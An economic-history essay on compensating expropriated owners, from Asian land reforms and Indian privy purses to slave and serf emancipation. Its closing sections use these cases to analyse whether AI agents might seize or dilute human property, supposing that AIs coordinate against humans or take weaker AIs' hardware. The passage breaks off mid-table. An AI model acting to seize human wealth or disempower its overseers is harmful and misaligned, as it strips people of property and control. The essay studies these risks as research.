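Taiwan avoided this problem in 1953 by paying partly in crops. The official price was 2.5 years' harvest of the main crop. Landlords received 70 percent of it in bonds payable in rice or sweet potatoes over ten years, and 30 percent in shares of four state-owned companies. Taiwan Review, a government magazine, reported that Wolf Ladejinsky, an American adviser who had worked on Japan's reform, regretted that Japan had not used such bonds. The government had an interest in publishing the compliment, but the point is sound, because a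 bond that promises 100 kilograms of rice still pays 100 kilograms if the price of rice rises fortyfold.

Taiwan's landlords still received less than the official price. Their bonds paid 4 percent interest. If investors wanted a return of 12 percent after inflation, bonds repaid in equal instalments over ten years would be worth about 70 percent of their face value. Many landlords had little experience of shares and sold them cheaply. If they sold their shares for half of face value, the package of 70 percent bonds and 30 percent shares was worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 64 percent of the official price.

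South Korea offered the least, one and a half years' worth of crops, in securities that paid out over five years. The government calculated each payment in rice but paid it in money, at an official rice price that was often below the market price. The Korean War began in June 1950, just as the reform was starting. According to SaKong and Koh (2010), in *The Korean Economy Six Decades of Growth and Development*, wartime delays and high inflation greatly reduced the value of the securities. For example, if the government fixed a payment at the current rice price but paid it a year late, after prices had doubled, the landlord could buy only half as much rice. Many landlords had expected bad terms and already sold land directly to their tenants.

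The table compares the payments in the three reforms with a full value of 5 years' crop. The last column is only a rough guide, especially for South Korea, where the figure is based on the assumption that delays and inflation halved the payment's value.

| | Official price | Share of full value promised | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | About 2 years' crop | 40% | 1% for money received in 1950 |
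| Taiwan | 2.5 years' crop | 50% | About 32% |
| South Korea | 1.5 years' crop | 30% | About 15% |

Japanese landlords who received their money earlier and spent it at once did better than the table suggests. Taiwan's figures look better if land is valued after the government limited rents to 37.5 percent of the crop in 1949. Land was then worth only 3.75 years' crop on the same assumptions, and the official price was two-thirds of that. As in Ireland, a rent cut had taken part of the landlords' wealth before anyone discussed compensation.

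### The samurai and their stipends

Japan had bought out an earlier class of rentiers in the 1870s. The samurai were hereditary warriors who lived on yearly stipends from their feudal lords. After the Meiji government abolished the lords' domains in 1871, it had to pay the stipends itself. By about 1873, the stipends took as much as half of all state revenue, according to Samurai Archives. The government was also building an army of conscripts, so it no longer needed a warrior class.

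Japan's Meiji government first invited samurai to exchange their stipends for cash and bonds, then made the exchange compulsory in 1876. It issued 174 million yen of bonds, worth nearly a third of national income. The terms were much harsher for the rich. Very large stipends were replaced with bonds worth five years' income that paid 5 percent interest, so a lord who had received 100,000 yen a year now received 25,000. The smallest stipends were replaced with bonds worth up to 14 years' income that paid 7 percent, so a retainer with 20 yen a year would get 280 yen in bonds and 19.60 yen in annual interest. The poorer samurai therefore lost the smallest share of their income, but many of them could not live on what remained.

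In early 1877 samurai from Satsuma, in the far south-west, rose against the government under Saigō Takamori, one of its former leaders. The conscript army took until September to defeat them. Samurai Archives reports that many scholars see the loss of stipends and other privileges as the main cause of this and earlier samurai revolts. But all samurai lost their stipends, and most did not rebel. The government printed money to pay for the war, and the price of rice roughly doubled by 1880, so bondholders who had stayed loyal could buy only about half as much rice with their interest.

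The bonds may also have given some samurai a reason to support the new regime. In 1876 the government let holders use them as capital for new banks, and within three years Japan had more than 150 national banks. A group of former lords pooled their bonds to found one of the largest, which then lent the government 15 million yen to fight the Satsuma rebels. In *Swords into Bank Shares*, Jha presents Meiji Japan as an example of how new financial assets can help build a coalition for reform. Jha has pursued this idea further with Kris Mitchener and Masanori Takashima.

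There was no large samurai revolt after 1877, which fits this argument but also fits a simpler explanation, that the government had just shown it could crush one. Government jobs probably mattered too. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* argues that the government weakened the opposition by employing members of the old elite with financial or administrative skills, since they were most able to lead a campaign against it.

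### India's promise to its princes

When India became independent in 1947, hereditary princes still ruled hundreds of states within its borders. The new government needed them to join the country and then give up their power. In return, it offered each a yearly payment called a privy purse. The purses were about a quarter of what the princes had earned before, according to an editorial note on Indian Kanoon, a legal database. The princes also kept palaces and other private property.

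The princes got about as strong a promise as a democracy can make. Article 291 of India's 1950 constitution, *Privy purse sums of Rulers*, exempted their purses from income tax and charged them to the government's main account, so Parliament didn't have to approve them every year. But by then the princes had handed over their armies and territory, and had nothing left to bargain with if the government broke the promise.

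Inflation eroded the purses first, because they were fixed sums and prices roughly doubled over the next two decades. Then Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, who was moving her party to the left, set out to abolish the purses. In September 1970 a constitutional amendment passed the lower house but fell short of two-thirds in the upper house by less than one vote. The government then tried to end the payments by presidential order, but the Supreme Court struck the order down. Gandhi called an early election and campaigned on a promise to remove poverty, and her party won 352 of 518 seats.

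The Parliament of India's *Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* deleted the guarantee of the princes' privy purses on 28 December and extinguished "all rights, liabilities and obligations" connected with the purses. The princes received nothing in exchange. In *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao Etc. Etc. v. Union of India* (1993), the Supreme Court of India upheld the abolition.

At an interest rate of 5 percent, a purse of 100 a year paid forever would have been worth 2,000 in 1950. The 22 payments up to 1971 were worth about 1,316, or 66 percent of that. If the purse was a quarter of the prince's old income, he received about 16 percent of what he had given up. The comparison is loose because much of that income was public revenue that he had spent as he liked, and few people today would call it his property.

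The majority gained almost no money when the purses were abolished. By 1970 the purses cost about 48 million rupees a year in a country of some 550 million people, or about 0.09 rupees per person. In the models of taxation and revolt, the poor take property because they want what it yields, but that motive can't explain this case. Gandhi's government said the purses were incompatible with an equal society, and abolishing them was an easy way to show voters which side it was on.

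### Why some payments survived

Cash was the safest form of payment, in line with the bargaining model. A prince who feared a 3 percent chance each year that the payments would stop should have valued a purse of 100 at only about 1,210, instead of the 2,000 it would have been worth without that risk, so he would have done better to take 1,300 in cash. But India's government was poor and had to settle with hundreds of princes at once, and paying purses let it spread the cost over decades. Governments with little credit tend to pay in promises, which are worth least when the government is weak.

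Few outsiders will lend such governments the money. Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin cite research on the Philippines in the 1990s, where foreign donors were reluctant to fund land purchases and the World Bank's rules kept it from financing compensation for existing property. Britain paid in Ireland because it governed the country and feared continued unrest there. The United States had similar fears in East Asia, but it didn't make up what Japanese landlords lost to inflation. Tenants were getting the land anyway, and the landlords couldn't hold up the reform to get more money.

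Credit also affected how much land landlords sold. In England and Wales, the share of owner-occupiers rose from 13 to about 37 percent between 1909 and 1927 without large state loans, as taxes and low rents led landowners to sell. Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin suggest that Ireland might have had about half as many farmer-owners without its land purchase schemes. So some landlords would have sold without any scheme, but mainly to tenants who had savings or could get a mortgage.

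Whether a government kept paying also depended on whom it owed. Landlords and samurai could sell their bonds, and many of the bonds ended up with banks and savers whom a default would have hurt. The British government couldn't stop paying on Irish land bonds without damaging a savings bank that millions of its own voters used. But a privy purse belonged to one prince, who couldn't sell it, so fewer than 300 families lost money when Gandhi abolished the purses.

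## Compensated emancipation of slaves and serfs

Governments that ended slavery and serfdom in the nineteenth century often paid the owners, as others later paid landlords in Ireland and Taiwan. Unlike the landlords, these owners were giving up a claim on the workers themselves. If that claim was unjust, as almost everyone now agrees, the workers had the best case for payment. Engerman (2012), in *Institutional change*, reports that governments of the time normally paid nothing to freed slaves or serfs. Many even had to help compensate their former owners, in cash or in years of unpaid labour.

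### Britain's £20 million

In August 1833 Parliament passed an Act to free more than 800,000 people in the British colonies, most of them in the Caribbean, and to pay their owners £20 million. The British state spent £48.8 million that year, according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020), so the payment equalled about 40 percent of annual spending. The Act described the money as compensation for "the Loss of such Services" as the slaves had provided.

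The owners could not prevent abolition, but they had enough power to improve its terms. The government originally planned to lend them £15 million, but their lobby persuaded it to give them £20 million instead. Many owners lived in Britain, and some sat in Parliament. *Legacies of British Slave-Ownership* (Hall, Draper et al., 2014) reports that between 5 and 10 percent of the British elite appear in the compensation records as owners, mortgage lenders, heirs or trustees.

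The slaves put pressure on Parliament too. *British Culpability in the Trading and Enslavement of Africans*, an AAIHS essay by the historian Sasha Turner, says that an 1823 rebellion in Demerara, now part of Guyana, alarmed Parliament with the prospect of "emancipation from below". At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of people rebelled in Jamaica. Troops defeated both revolts, but the owners had reason to fear that they would get a worse deal if they waited.

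Turner puts the market value of the slaves in the British West Indies at about £47 million. By that estimate, owners received 43 percent of market value in money. They also received labour through a system called apprenticeship, which required most freed people to keep working for their former owners without pay for about three-quarters of the working week. The Act limited apprenticeship to six years for field workers and four for others, but it ended for everyone in 1838.

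According to Turner, the freed people worked off the remaining £27 million as apprentices, but that figure is probably too high. If a slave earned the owner 10 percent of their market value each year, and an apprentice earned three-quarters of that, four years of apprenticeship would have been worth about 24 percent of market value at a 10 percent discount rate. Together with the compensation money, owners would have received about two-thirds of what the slaves had been worth to them.

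Britain could afford the £20 million in compensation because it could borrow cheaply. A syndicate led by the bankers Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore raised £15 million, and the government paid the other £5 million in tradable government debt. At 3.5 percent interest, the £20 million cost taxpayers £700,000 a year, less than 1.5 percent of state spending. The government redeemed the last of the debt in 2015, but Full Fact points out that nobody knows how much of the original loan was left by then, because many investors could have taken their money back earlier.

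Owners who received stock soon sold it. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) uses 13,500 transactions in the Bank of England's records to trace £3.4 million of stock, awarded mainly to owners in Mauritius, the Cape of Good Hope and the Virgin Islands. Of this, £2.2 million went to accounts under ten names. The largest accounts belonged to partners in London banks and merchant firms, who charged owners a commission. By 1844 the owners and their agents had sold almost all the stock. Like the Irish landlords who sold their land bonds, they would then have lost nothing if the government had stopped paying.

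Some owners complained bitterly anyway. *When Cape Slavery Ended* (2020) mentions an often-repeated estimate that Afrikaner owners lost four-fifths of the value of their slaves. This seems too high. The Cape's share of the compensation came to about £32 per slave. If that was a fifth of market value, the average slave there was worth about £160, but the highest average price Engerman gives for any British sugar colony is £115, in British Guiana.

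Market value is also an imperfect measure of what owners lost, because they kept the land and the freed people still needed to earn a living. Suppose a worker produced £20 a year and cost £8 to feed and house, so the owner made £12 under slavery. If freed workers had nowhere else to go and accepted a wage of £9, the owner still made £11. If they could farm for themselves and would work only for £16, the owner made £4.

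Engerman's figures on sugar production broadly fit this. In crowded Barbados, output was about 5 percent higher in 1839–46 than in the last decade of slavery. In Jamaica, which had seven times as much land per person, it fell by half. Trinidad had even more land per person, but its output rose, partly because planters brought in indentured workers from abroad. Barbadian planters may therefore have received compensation for a fairly small loss.

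### Free-womb laws

Some governments ended slavery at almost no cost to owners or taxpayers by making the children of slaves work for years before going free. Pennsylvania's law of 1780 left existing slaves enslaved and freed children born afterwards to enslaved mothers only once they had served the mother's owner until the age of 28. Most other northern US states passed similar "free-womb" laws, according to Jenny Bourne's survey of American slavery. Argentina followed in 1813, several other South American countries in the 1820s, and Cuba and Brazil around 1870. Slavery itself usually lasted decades longer, until 1853 in Argentina and until 1854 in Venezuela, 33 years after its free-womb law.

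Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's *Philanthropy at Bargain Prices* (1974) found that such laws cost owners very little, and that the slaves and their children bore most of the cost of emancipation. Owners kept every living slave for life. They lost only part of the value of children not yet born, and most of that value lay far in the future. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $100 of profit that an owner would have made when a child turned 28 was worth only about $7 at the child's birth.

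If a tenth of an enslaved woman's price reflected the children she might have, and women made up half the value of an owner's slaves, then under a law freeing all future children at birth the owner would have lost 5 percent of the slaves' total value. This is a rough upper limit, because owners received years of service from those children, which reduced the loss.

Legislators seem to have chosen the age of freedom with owners' costs in mind. Goldin (1973), in *The Economics of Emancipation*, cites estimates that girls began to earn more than they cost at about seven and a half and boys at eight and a half. If the law had freed children soon after those ages, owners would have lost money on raising them and might have abandoned them as babies. Goldin credits Engerman with the suggestion that New York and New Jersey set the age so that a newborn was worth roughly nothing to the owner, which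 would limit abandonment without prolonging servitude more than necessary.

Some owners avoided even this small loss by selling people to the South, where one slave could bring a profit of £40. New York had 20,343 slaves in 1800 and 10,088 in 1820. With normal population growth there would have been about 29,000. Goldin concludes that owners had freed, abandoned or smuggled away the other 19,000, and cites a historian who thinks smuggling was important.

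### Russia's serfs and the price of land

Russia's 1861 emancipation covered about 22 million serfs on private estates. The government lacked Britain's credit, so it made the freed serfs repay the cost of compensating landlords. Officially, landlords received compensation only for the land they gave up, not for the loss of their serfs.

Officials set the price by dividing the serf's quitrent, a yearly cash payment to the landlord, by 0.06, so a quitrent of 6 roubles gave a price of 100 roubles. If the peasants took a full-sized allotment, the state paid the landlord 80 roubles in bonds, and the peasants owed the landlord the other 20 directly. They then repaid the state 4.80 roubles a year for 49 years.

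This formula let landlords include compensation for losing their serfs in the price of the land. Around Moscow and further north, where the soil was poor, many serfs paid their quitrent from what they earned as carters, weavers or traders. Suppose a serf paid 10 roubles, of which only 5 came from the land. The official price was 10 / 0.06 = 167 roubles, although the land was worth only about 83. The rest compensated the landlord for losing his claim on the serf's other earnings.

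In 1906 the economist A. E. Lositskii compared the official prices with market prices from 1863 to 1872 and calculated that peasants had to pay 867 million roubles for land worth 648 million, an overcharge of 34 percent. The overcharge was 90 percent in the less fertile provinces, but there was none in the western provinces, where the government had cut prices because of the Polish revolt. These figures appear in many histories, but Evsey Domar questioned them in 1989, and Steven Hoch argued in 2004 that flawed averages had exaggerated the gap. One would expect this regional pattern if quitrents included other earnings, so some overcharging in the north seems likely even if the national figure is too high.

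Landlords didn't receive everything the peasants owed. The bonds they received sold below face value. If a landlord sold them for 75 percent of face value, the state's payment was worth about 80 percent of the land's market value, by Lositskii's figures. The state also deducted what landlords already owed to its banks, and by 1871 these deductions had absorbed nearly half of the state's total payments. The deductions cleared the landlords' debts but left many landlords with little cash to hire workers.

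Peasants fell behind on their payments, and the government reduced the amounts due in the 1880s. After peasants burned and looted estates across the country during the revolution of 1905, the government halved the payments for 1906 and cancelled them from 1907. As in Ireland in 1932, the former owners lost nothing when the payments stopped, because the state had already paid them.

### The American buyout that never happened

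A buyout in the United States would have been much larger relative to the economy than Britain's. Goldin estimates that buying every slave at 1860 prices would have cost $2.7 billion. Spread over thirty years at 6 percent interest, this would have come to $7.25 a year for each white American, or about 5 percent of average income. The economic historian Roger Ransom notes in an essay on the Civil War that payments over 25 years would have tripled federal spending, because the government was then so small.

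The war cost far more. *The Economic Cost of the American Civil War* (Goldin and Lewis, 1975) estimates its direct cost at about $6.7 billion in 1860 dollars, including military spending, destroyed property and the lost earnings of the dead and wounded. It estimates the total loss of consumption, much of it in the South after the war, at $14.7 billion. Up to $2 billion of that loss arose because freed people chose to work less than their owners had forced them to, which was a gain for them.

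Even with hindsight, a buyout would have saved the North much less than these totals suggest. If people outside the future Confederacy had paid the full $2.7 billion, it would have cost them about $115 each. The war cost them about $183 each in lost consumption, not counting the consumption of those who died. A northern taxpayer in 1860 who cared only about money would have refused to pay if they thought the chance of such a war was below 63 percent.

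Slaveholders didn't want to sell either. According to Ransom, slaves were worth about as much as all the farmland and farm buildings in the South, and their work provided 31 percent of white people's income in the seven main cotton states. Slave prices also rose about 5 percent a year in the 1850s. But a full market price would have covered all of this, so money alone doesn't explain why they refused.

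Econlib's *slavery compensation and the limits of economics* argues that slaveholders cared more about domination than money, and that no price would have been enough. Its evidence is that white southerners used violence and segregation to keep control for a century after the Civil War, even though this was costly. The market price of a slave wouldn't reflect the value planters placed on domination, because a planter who sold one slave still lived in a society where white people ruled over black people. Before the war, slaveholders also had little reason to accept less than they wanted, because the Constitution protected slavery in the states where it existed.

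Once the war began, the offers kept falling:

| Date | Proposal | Payment per slave |
|---|---|---|
| November 1861 | Abraham Lincoln's plan for Delaware | $400 |
| April 1862 | District of Columbia emancipation act | About $300 |
| February 1865 | Lincoln's proposal for all the slave states | About $100 |
| December 1865 | Thirteenth Amendment | Nothing |

Delaware had only 1,798 slaves, and Lincoln pointed out that buying them would cost less than half a day of war. His supporters there dropped the plan because they expected to lose narrowly in the state legislature. Only owners in the District of Columbia, whom Congress could overrule, received compensation. They got less than half of the 1860 price, and Goldin suggests that they readily accepted because they feared expropriation. A bill in the House of Representatives would have given Delaware, Missouri and other border states bonds worth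 $300 for each slave they freed, but most of their congressmen rejected Lincoln's appeals to accept compensation. Lincoln's cabinet rejected the 1865 proposal, meant to end the fighting. Owners in Delaware and Kentucky, which had stayed in the Union, then lost their slaves without compensation.

### Haiti and Brazil

In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, slaves were nearly nine-tenths of the population when they revolted in 1791. France abolished slavery in all its colonies in 1794. Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to regain control of Saint-Domingue, but disease and the former slaves defeated it, and Haiti became independent in 1804. The owners lost their land as well as their slaves. Engerman notes that this is the only major case in which slaves ended slavery by revolt.

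Twenty-one years later, in 1825, France used its navy to obtain some compensation for the former colonists. King Charles X sent warships to Haiti with an order that recognised its independence in return for 150 million francs. France had valued the colonists' losses at about ten times that amount. Haiti had to borrow 30 million francs from French bankers for the first instalment, and received only 24 million after fees. In 1838 France reduced the total to 90 million francs, or about 6 percent of the estimated losses. Haitians had won their freedom by force, but they were still paying this compensation decades later and raised much of the money through taxes on their coffee exports.

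Brazil's slaves gained their freedom without having to win a war. The free-womb law of 1871 let owners keep the children of slaves until they were 21 or give them up at eight for a government bond, and nearly all owners kept them. In the 1880s abolitionists helped large numbers of slaves leave São Paulo's coffee plantations, and in 1887 army officers asked the government not to use soldiers to catch them. Many planters began to free their slaves in return for a promise to stay until the harvest, because without them the planters would have had no workers.

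In May 1888 Brazil's government freed the remaining slaves, about 700,000 people, and paid the owners nothing. By then slaves could walk away and nobody would bring them back, so the owners' claims on them were worth almost nothing. Angry planters withdrew their support from the monarchy, which fell to a military coup in November 1889. The new republic didn't pay them either. In 1890 its finance minister, Rui Barbosa, ordered officials to burn the records of slave ownership, which made claims for compensation much harder to prove.

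### Owners' power, public credit and the threat of revolt

| | Owners' power | The state's credit | Slaves' or serfs' capacity to resist | What owners received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1833 | Strong lobby in Parliament | Very good | Large revolts, which troops defeated | 43% of market value in money, plus unpaid labour |
| Russia, 1861 | Nobles ran the countryside | Poor | Frequent local unrest | Bonds worth roughly 80% of the land's value |
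| US South, 1865 | None after military defeat | Strained by war | Many fled or joined the Union army | Nothing |
| Haiti, 1804 and 1825 | None until France intervened | Very poor | Won a revolution | Nothing at first, then about 6% of losses |
| Brazil, 1888 | Falling as the army withdrew its help | Fair | Mass flight | No money, but years of children's labour |

Whether owners were compensated depended mostly on their power. Britain had the best credit of these countries, but the United States could borrow too, and it paid slaveholders almost nothing once it had defeated them. Credit had more effect on who bore the cost. Britain's government could charge it to taxpayers over many decades, while Russia's couldn't and collected the money from the peasants.

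Resistance made compensation more likely when troops could still put it down, because governments had a reason to pay owners for the sake of peace. It made compensation less likely when a revolt succeeded or nobody would stop people from fleeing, because owners then had nothing left to sell. Both effects fit the bargaining model of buyouts.

The dates of serf emancipation also suggest that governments reacted to unrest. Engerman lists 38 decrees that began to free serfs in European states between 1771 and 1864. None date from 1821 to 1830. Five were issued in 1831 and 1832, just after a wave of revolutions, and eleven in 1848 and 1849, during another. Many of these states were tiny German principalities that copied their neighbours, so the decrees are not independent evidence. But rulers had known the arguments against serfdom for decades, and many acted only when there was a revolution nearby.

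### The argument over paying owners

Some abolitionists rejected compensation. The American Anti-Slavery Society declared in 1833 that paying planters would surrender the principle that "man cannot hold property in man". It added that if anyone deserved compensation, the slaves did. Turner similarly objects in the AAIHS essay that Britain condemned property in people and then paid for it. Payment also affected how the owners saw themselves. Hall and colleagues write that because the nation had accepted responsibility for slavery, former owners saw no reason to feel individual guilt and soon joined in celebrating Britain's moral superiority.

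William Wilberforce, who had led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament, took the other side. Shortly before he died in July 1833, he thanked God that he had lived to see "a day in which England is willing to give twenty millions sterling" to abolish slavery. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that in an ideal world the slaves would have received the money, but that paying the owners was the only practical and peaceful way to free them.

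Someone who thinks slavery is theft can accept this defence, just as a family can pay a ransom without conceding that the kidnapper owns the victim. The comparison justifies paying only what it takes to free the victims, and only if there is no better way. Abolition in 1833 plausibly required some payment, because the owners were strong in Parliament, but it is harder to show that it required the full £20 million and apprenticeship as well. In 1838 the colonial legislatures, under pressure from abolitionists and the British government, voted to end apprenticeship two years early without further payment to the owners.

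The practical defence also doesn't explain why the freed people got nothing. Parliament could have paid them as well as the owners. A grant of £5 to each of the 800,000 would have cost £4 million, a fifth of what the owners received, and might have let some of them rent land instead of returning to the plantations. But the freed people had no vote and no part in the negotiations.

The United States had less excuse, because after 1865 it no longer needed the owners' consent. During the war, the Union army had settled freed families on land that planters had abandoned along the coast of South Carolina and Georgia. In the autumn of 1865, President Andrew Johnson ordered most of it returned to its former owners. The freedmen of Edisto Island, South Carolina, petitioned him to let them rent or buy the land they had worked as slaves, but most of them lost it.

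## Historical analogies in the debate over human property among AIs

One argument for giving land to freed slaves is that a family that owns land has a reason to defend the laws that protect it. Some writers on AI similarly argue that if AI agents could own property, they might leave human owners alone, because anything that made property in general less safe would hurt the agents too. Nobody can yet test this on a real society of AI agents, so both sides of the debate argue from historical cases.

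### Alaska and the fear of being next

Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. In his essay *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, he asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion excluding federal property. He says they could amend the Constitution to do it, and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less. He cites the economic collapse under War Communism as evidence. He argues that AIs with property would reason the same way about taking human property, even if humans did no work.

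If Alaska's wealth were divided among all other Americans, each would get about $3,000. American households own more than $150 trillion, so a fall of less than 1 percent in the value of everyone's property would cancel the gain. The revolt condition applies here too, since seizure benefits those who seize only if the owners' share of total wealth is larger than the fraction the seizure destroys. Alaskans are safe partly because they own so little of the total. If humans owned half of all wealth, AIs would lose by seizing it only if the fear that followed destroyed more than half of all wealth.

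Idle humans also differ from working AIs much more than Alaskans differ from other Americans. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan objects that AIs could take property from those who produce nothing without giving productive AIs any reason to worry. Assadi replies that no AI model stays productive forever. Once a better model replaces it, it will be as unproductive as the humans but will still own its savings, so it has reason to oppose a rule that the unproductive lose their property.

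That reply applies to agents that expect to outlive their usefulness and care about their savings, but it has little force for an agent that will stop running tonight or one that expects upgrades to keep it employable. Filan thinks engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, unlike human brains, which did not evolve that way. Assadi answers that humans might be upgraded too.

AIs with nothing to fear from a seizure of human property might still need the help of AIs that would feel threatened by it. Filan imagines an economy where the strongest AIs do 60 percent of the work and weaker ones do 40 percent. Suppose the weaker AIs earn 40 units a year and humans receive 5 in rent. If seizing the humans' property frightens the weaker AIs into demanding 15 percent more pay, the strongest AIs pay an extra 6 units a year to gain 5. But if humans receive 30 units, the seizure is profitable unless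 the weaker AIs demand at least 75 percent more.

Filan points out that the strongest AIs could take the weaker ones' hardware as well, and run more copies of themselves on it. Assadi replies that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own. Some simple jobs may also suit small models best, in which case the strongest AIs would have to build new small models.

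### Seizures that stopped at one group

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, expects that AIs could coordinate to take human property while respecting each other's. He says this has happened often to groups with a lot of wealth but little power. In 1290, for example, King Edward I of England expelled the country's Jews and took their houses and the debts owed to them, and there is little sign that Christian landowners then feared for their own estates. On a larger scale, white Americans had secure property among themselves for two centuries while denying enslaved people ownership of their own bodies.

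Assadi discusses another American case, the removal of the Cherokees. President Thomas Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, so that they would need much less land and could give up the rest. Many did, and by the late 1820s the Cherokees had plantations, a written constitution and a newspaper. In the 1830s the government forced them west anyway, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 died. Assadi blames President Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that the policy was a mistake even for the Americans, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the Indian Wars became more costly.

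Taking land by force can be expensive. The Seminoles of Florida fought removal from 1835 to 1842, and the war cost the United States some $30 million or more, compared with the $5 million it had promised the Cherokees for their land. But federal taxpayers paid for the war, while Georgia gave Cherokee land by lottery to its white citizens, who didn't conclude that their own farms were at risk.

The case also raises a problem for Assadi's proposal, which relies on humans and AIs sharing a legal system. Federal treaties guaranteed the Cherokees' land, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. These protections failed because the president and the state had little wish to enforce them. Even under Jefferson's policy, the Cherokees would have lost most of their land. Assadi told Filan that the policy amounted to a partly forced sale, which he thought was economically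 rational but not necessarily just. Filan had asked whether this kind of partial expropriation was a more likely danger than total loss, and Assadi agreed that humans might one day fight a war and end up with less than they were supposed to get.

Assadi also notes that conquerors have seldom taken everything. One of the Mongols' advisers is said to have talked them out of turning northern China into pasture by pointing out that they could tax its farmers. The British let many Indian princes keep their lands and titles. But the farmers produced the taxes and the princes helped the British govern cheaply, whereas a human who only collects rent does neither. After independence, the princes lost their states and then their pensions to a government that no longer needed them.

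Seizing one group's property does sometimes make people afraid to do business with others. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) cites the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition imprisoned rich merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. Foreign merchants could not collect what the prisoners owed them, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

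Portugal and England may have differed because of who owed money to whom. England's Jews were lenders, and their ruin cost other lenders nothing, whereas the Portuguese merchants also borrowed, so their ruin hurt their creditors. Humans who live on rents and dividends would be closer to the position of England's Jews, since AIs would be paying them. They would be safer if AIs owned many of the same shares and bonds, as British savers owned Irish land bonds, because a default would then hurt AIs too.

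For AIs to seize only humans' property, they would have to see themselves as one side and humans as the other. Assadi doubts they would, because a society can divide in many other ways, including into coalitions that mix humans and AIs. He thinks denying AIs rights would make a human–AI division more likely, and compares this to slave revolts that killed free people indiscriminately. In Haiti in 1804, for instance, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French. But fear of such a revolt doesn't always lead to rights. After Nat Turner's rebellion in 1831, Virginia's legislature debated ending slavery, decided against it and tightened its control over black people.

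### Aristocrats who lost their place

Human owners could also lose their position without anybody taking their property. The argument that competition would dilute human ownership rests on a comparison with the landed aristocracy. Within one or two centuries of the start of the Industrial Revolution, Europe's aristocrats had become a minor force, even in countries where nobody confiscated their estates.

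There are several reasons to expect humans to follow the same path. The most profitable assets may be new ones, as factories and railways were, and the owners of old assets may be slow to buy them. Investors can't just buy a share of everything, because much of the growth happens in young firms that are hard for outsiders to invest in. Owners also can't charge each borrower or tenant the most that person would pay, since they don't know how profitable a new business will be. A landlord who understood wheat could take nearly all of a farmer's surplus, but had little idea how much rent a cotton mill could pay. Managers also know more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers might be much harder to supervise than human ones.

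Small losses of this kind add up. If humans lose 1 percent of their share of wealth to AIs in each round of growth, they keep about 90 percent of their original share after 10 rounds, half after 69, and 37 percent after 100. Fast growth would shorten the rounds, so these losses would come sooner.

The result depends on what part of human property passes to AIs. It may be more realistic to assume that AIs receive a fraction of the gains and none of the original property. Suppose humans own everything at the start, everyone reinvests, and the economy doubles ten times, to 1,024 times its original size.

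| Fraction of humans' gains that goes to AIs | Human share after ten doublings | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

A 1 percent leak now hardly matters, while a 50 percent leak reduces humans to a small minority of owners. Even then, humans are still 58 times richer than before. Those who spent their income instead of reinvesting it would fall behind faster.

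The main reply to the comparison of humans with aristocrats is that a class can lose its dominance while its members become better off. Many landowners invested in industry, and nearly all of them eventually had better medicine and transport than their ancestors. On this view, a peaceful decline in humans' share of wealth and power need not harm individual humans.

British history supports both sides. The economist Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland was worth about four years of national income in 1700 and less than half a year's by 1910. Families with land under London or over coal did very well, and the Duke of Westminster is still worth about £10 billion. But the families who are still rich are the easiest to remember. Others sold up, and owners demolished more than a thousand country houses in the twentieth century. Dilution was also not the only cause of the landowners' decline,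 since Parliament taxed large inheritances from 1894 and bought out landlords in Ireland. In France and Russia, revolutionaries took many estates by force.

Industrialists and workers could build up wealth because they earned more than they needed to live. An AI agent on subsistence wages spends everything it earns on hardware and energy, so it can't save and dilute human owners' share of property. Assadi expects AIs to earn high wages, invest them and eventually control most property. If competition between copies keeps wages at subsistence instead, human owners' share would be diluted much more slowly, but the owners would face a poorer majority with more to gain from taking their wealth.

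By the Alaska argument, owners are safer when they hold a smaller share of wealth, because there is less to take from them. If humans held 6 percent of all wealth, seizing it would be worthwhile only if the seizure destroyed less than 6 percent of all wealth. This is similar to Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, in which humans live well on a tiny share of a vast economy.

### Pensioners who depend on workers

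Working taxpayers already support many retirees. By one rough estimate, an American with a six-figure salary pays about a fifth of it to support old people. Few would voluntarily give that much to strangers, some of whom are millionaires. They pay because the alternatives, such as emigrating or becoming an outlaw, are worse. AIs might support humans for the same reason, as long as the tax was moderate and the AIs were free to work and own property.

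Pensioners have two protections that idle humans might lack. One, as Hanson acknowledged, is that workers expect to grow old themselves, though Assadi's point about obsolescence might give AIs a similar expectation. The other is that pensioners vote. In the 2024 US election, about three-quarters of citizens over 65 did, compared with less than half of those under 25.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that humans would keep such power. As Zvi summarises the objection, humans' share of capital and of useful military force would go to zero, their threats would stop working, and they would then lose control of the state. Few groups in history have kept their political power after losing their economic power. Britain's landed peers did for a while. The value of their land fell sharply from the late 1870s, but they could block legislation in the House of Lords until 1911. A few decades of delay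 might be enough for a human pensioner, but would be a very long time for fast-running AIs.

The comparison also holds only if workers can afford the tax. Paying 8 billion humans $50,000 a year would cost $400 trillion, or $50 for each of 8 trillion agents. An agent that earns $1,000 and needs all of it to keep running can't pay even that. The money would have to come from property or from agents that earn more than subsistence, so humans would rely on wealth that others might want to take.

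### Partners in trade

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, put more weight on trade than on fear. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best to attack whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Their illustrative payoffs are:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
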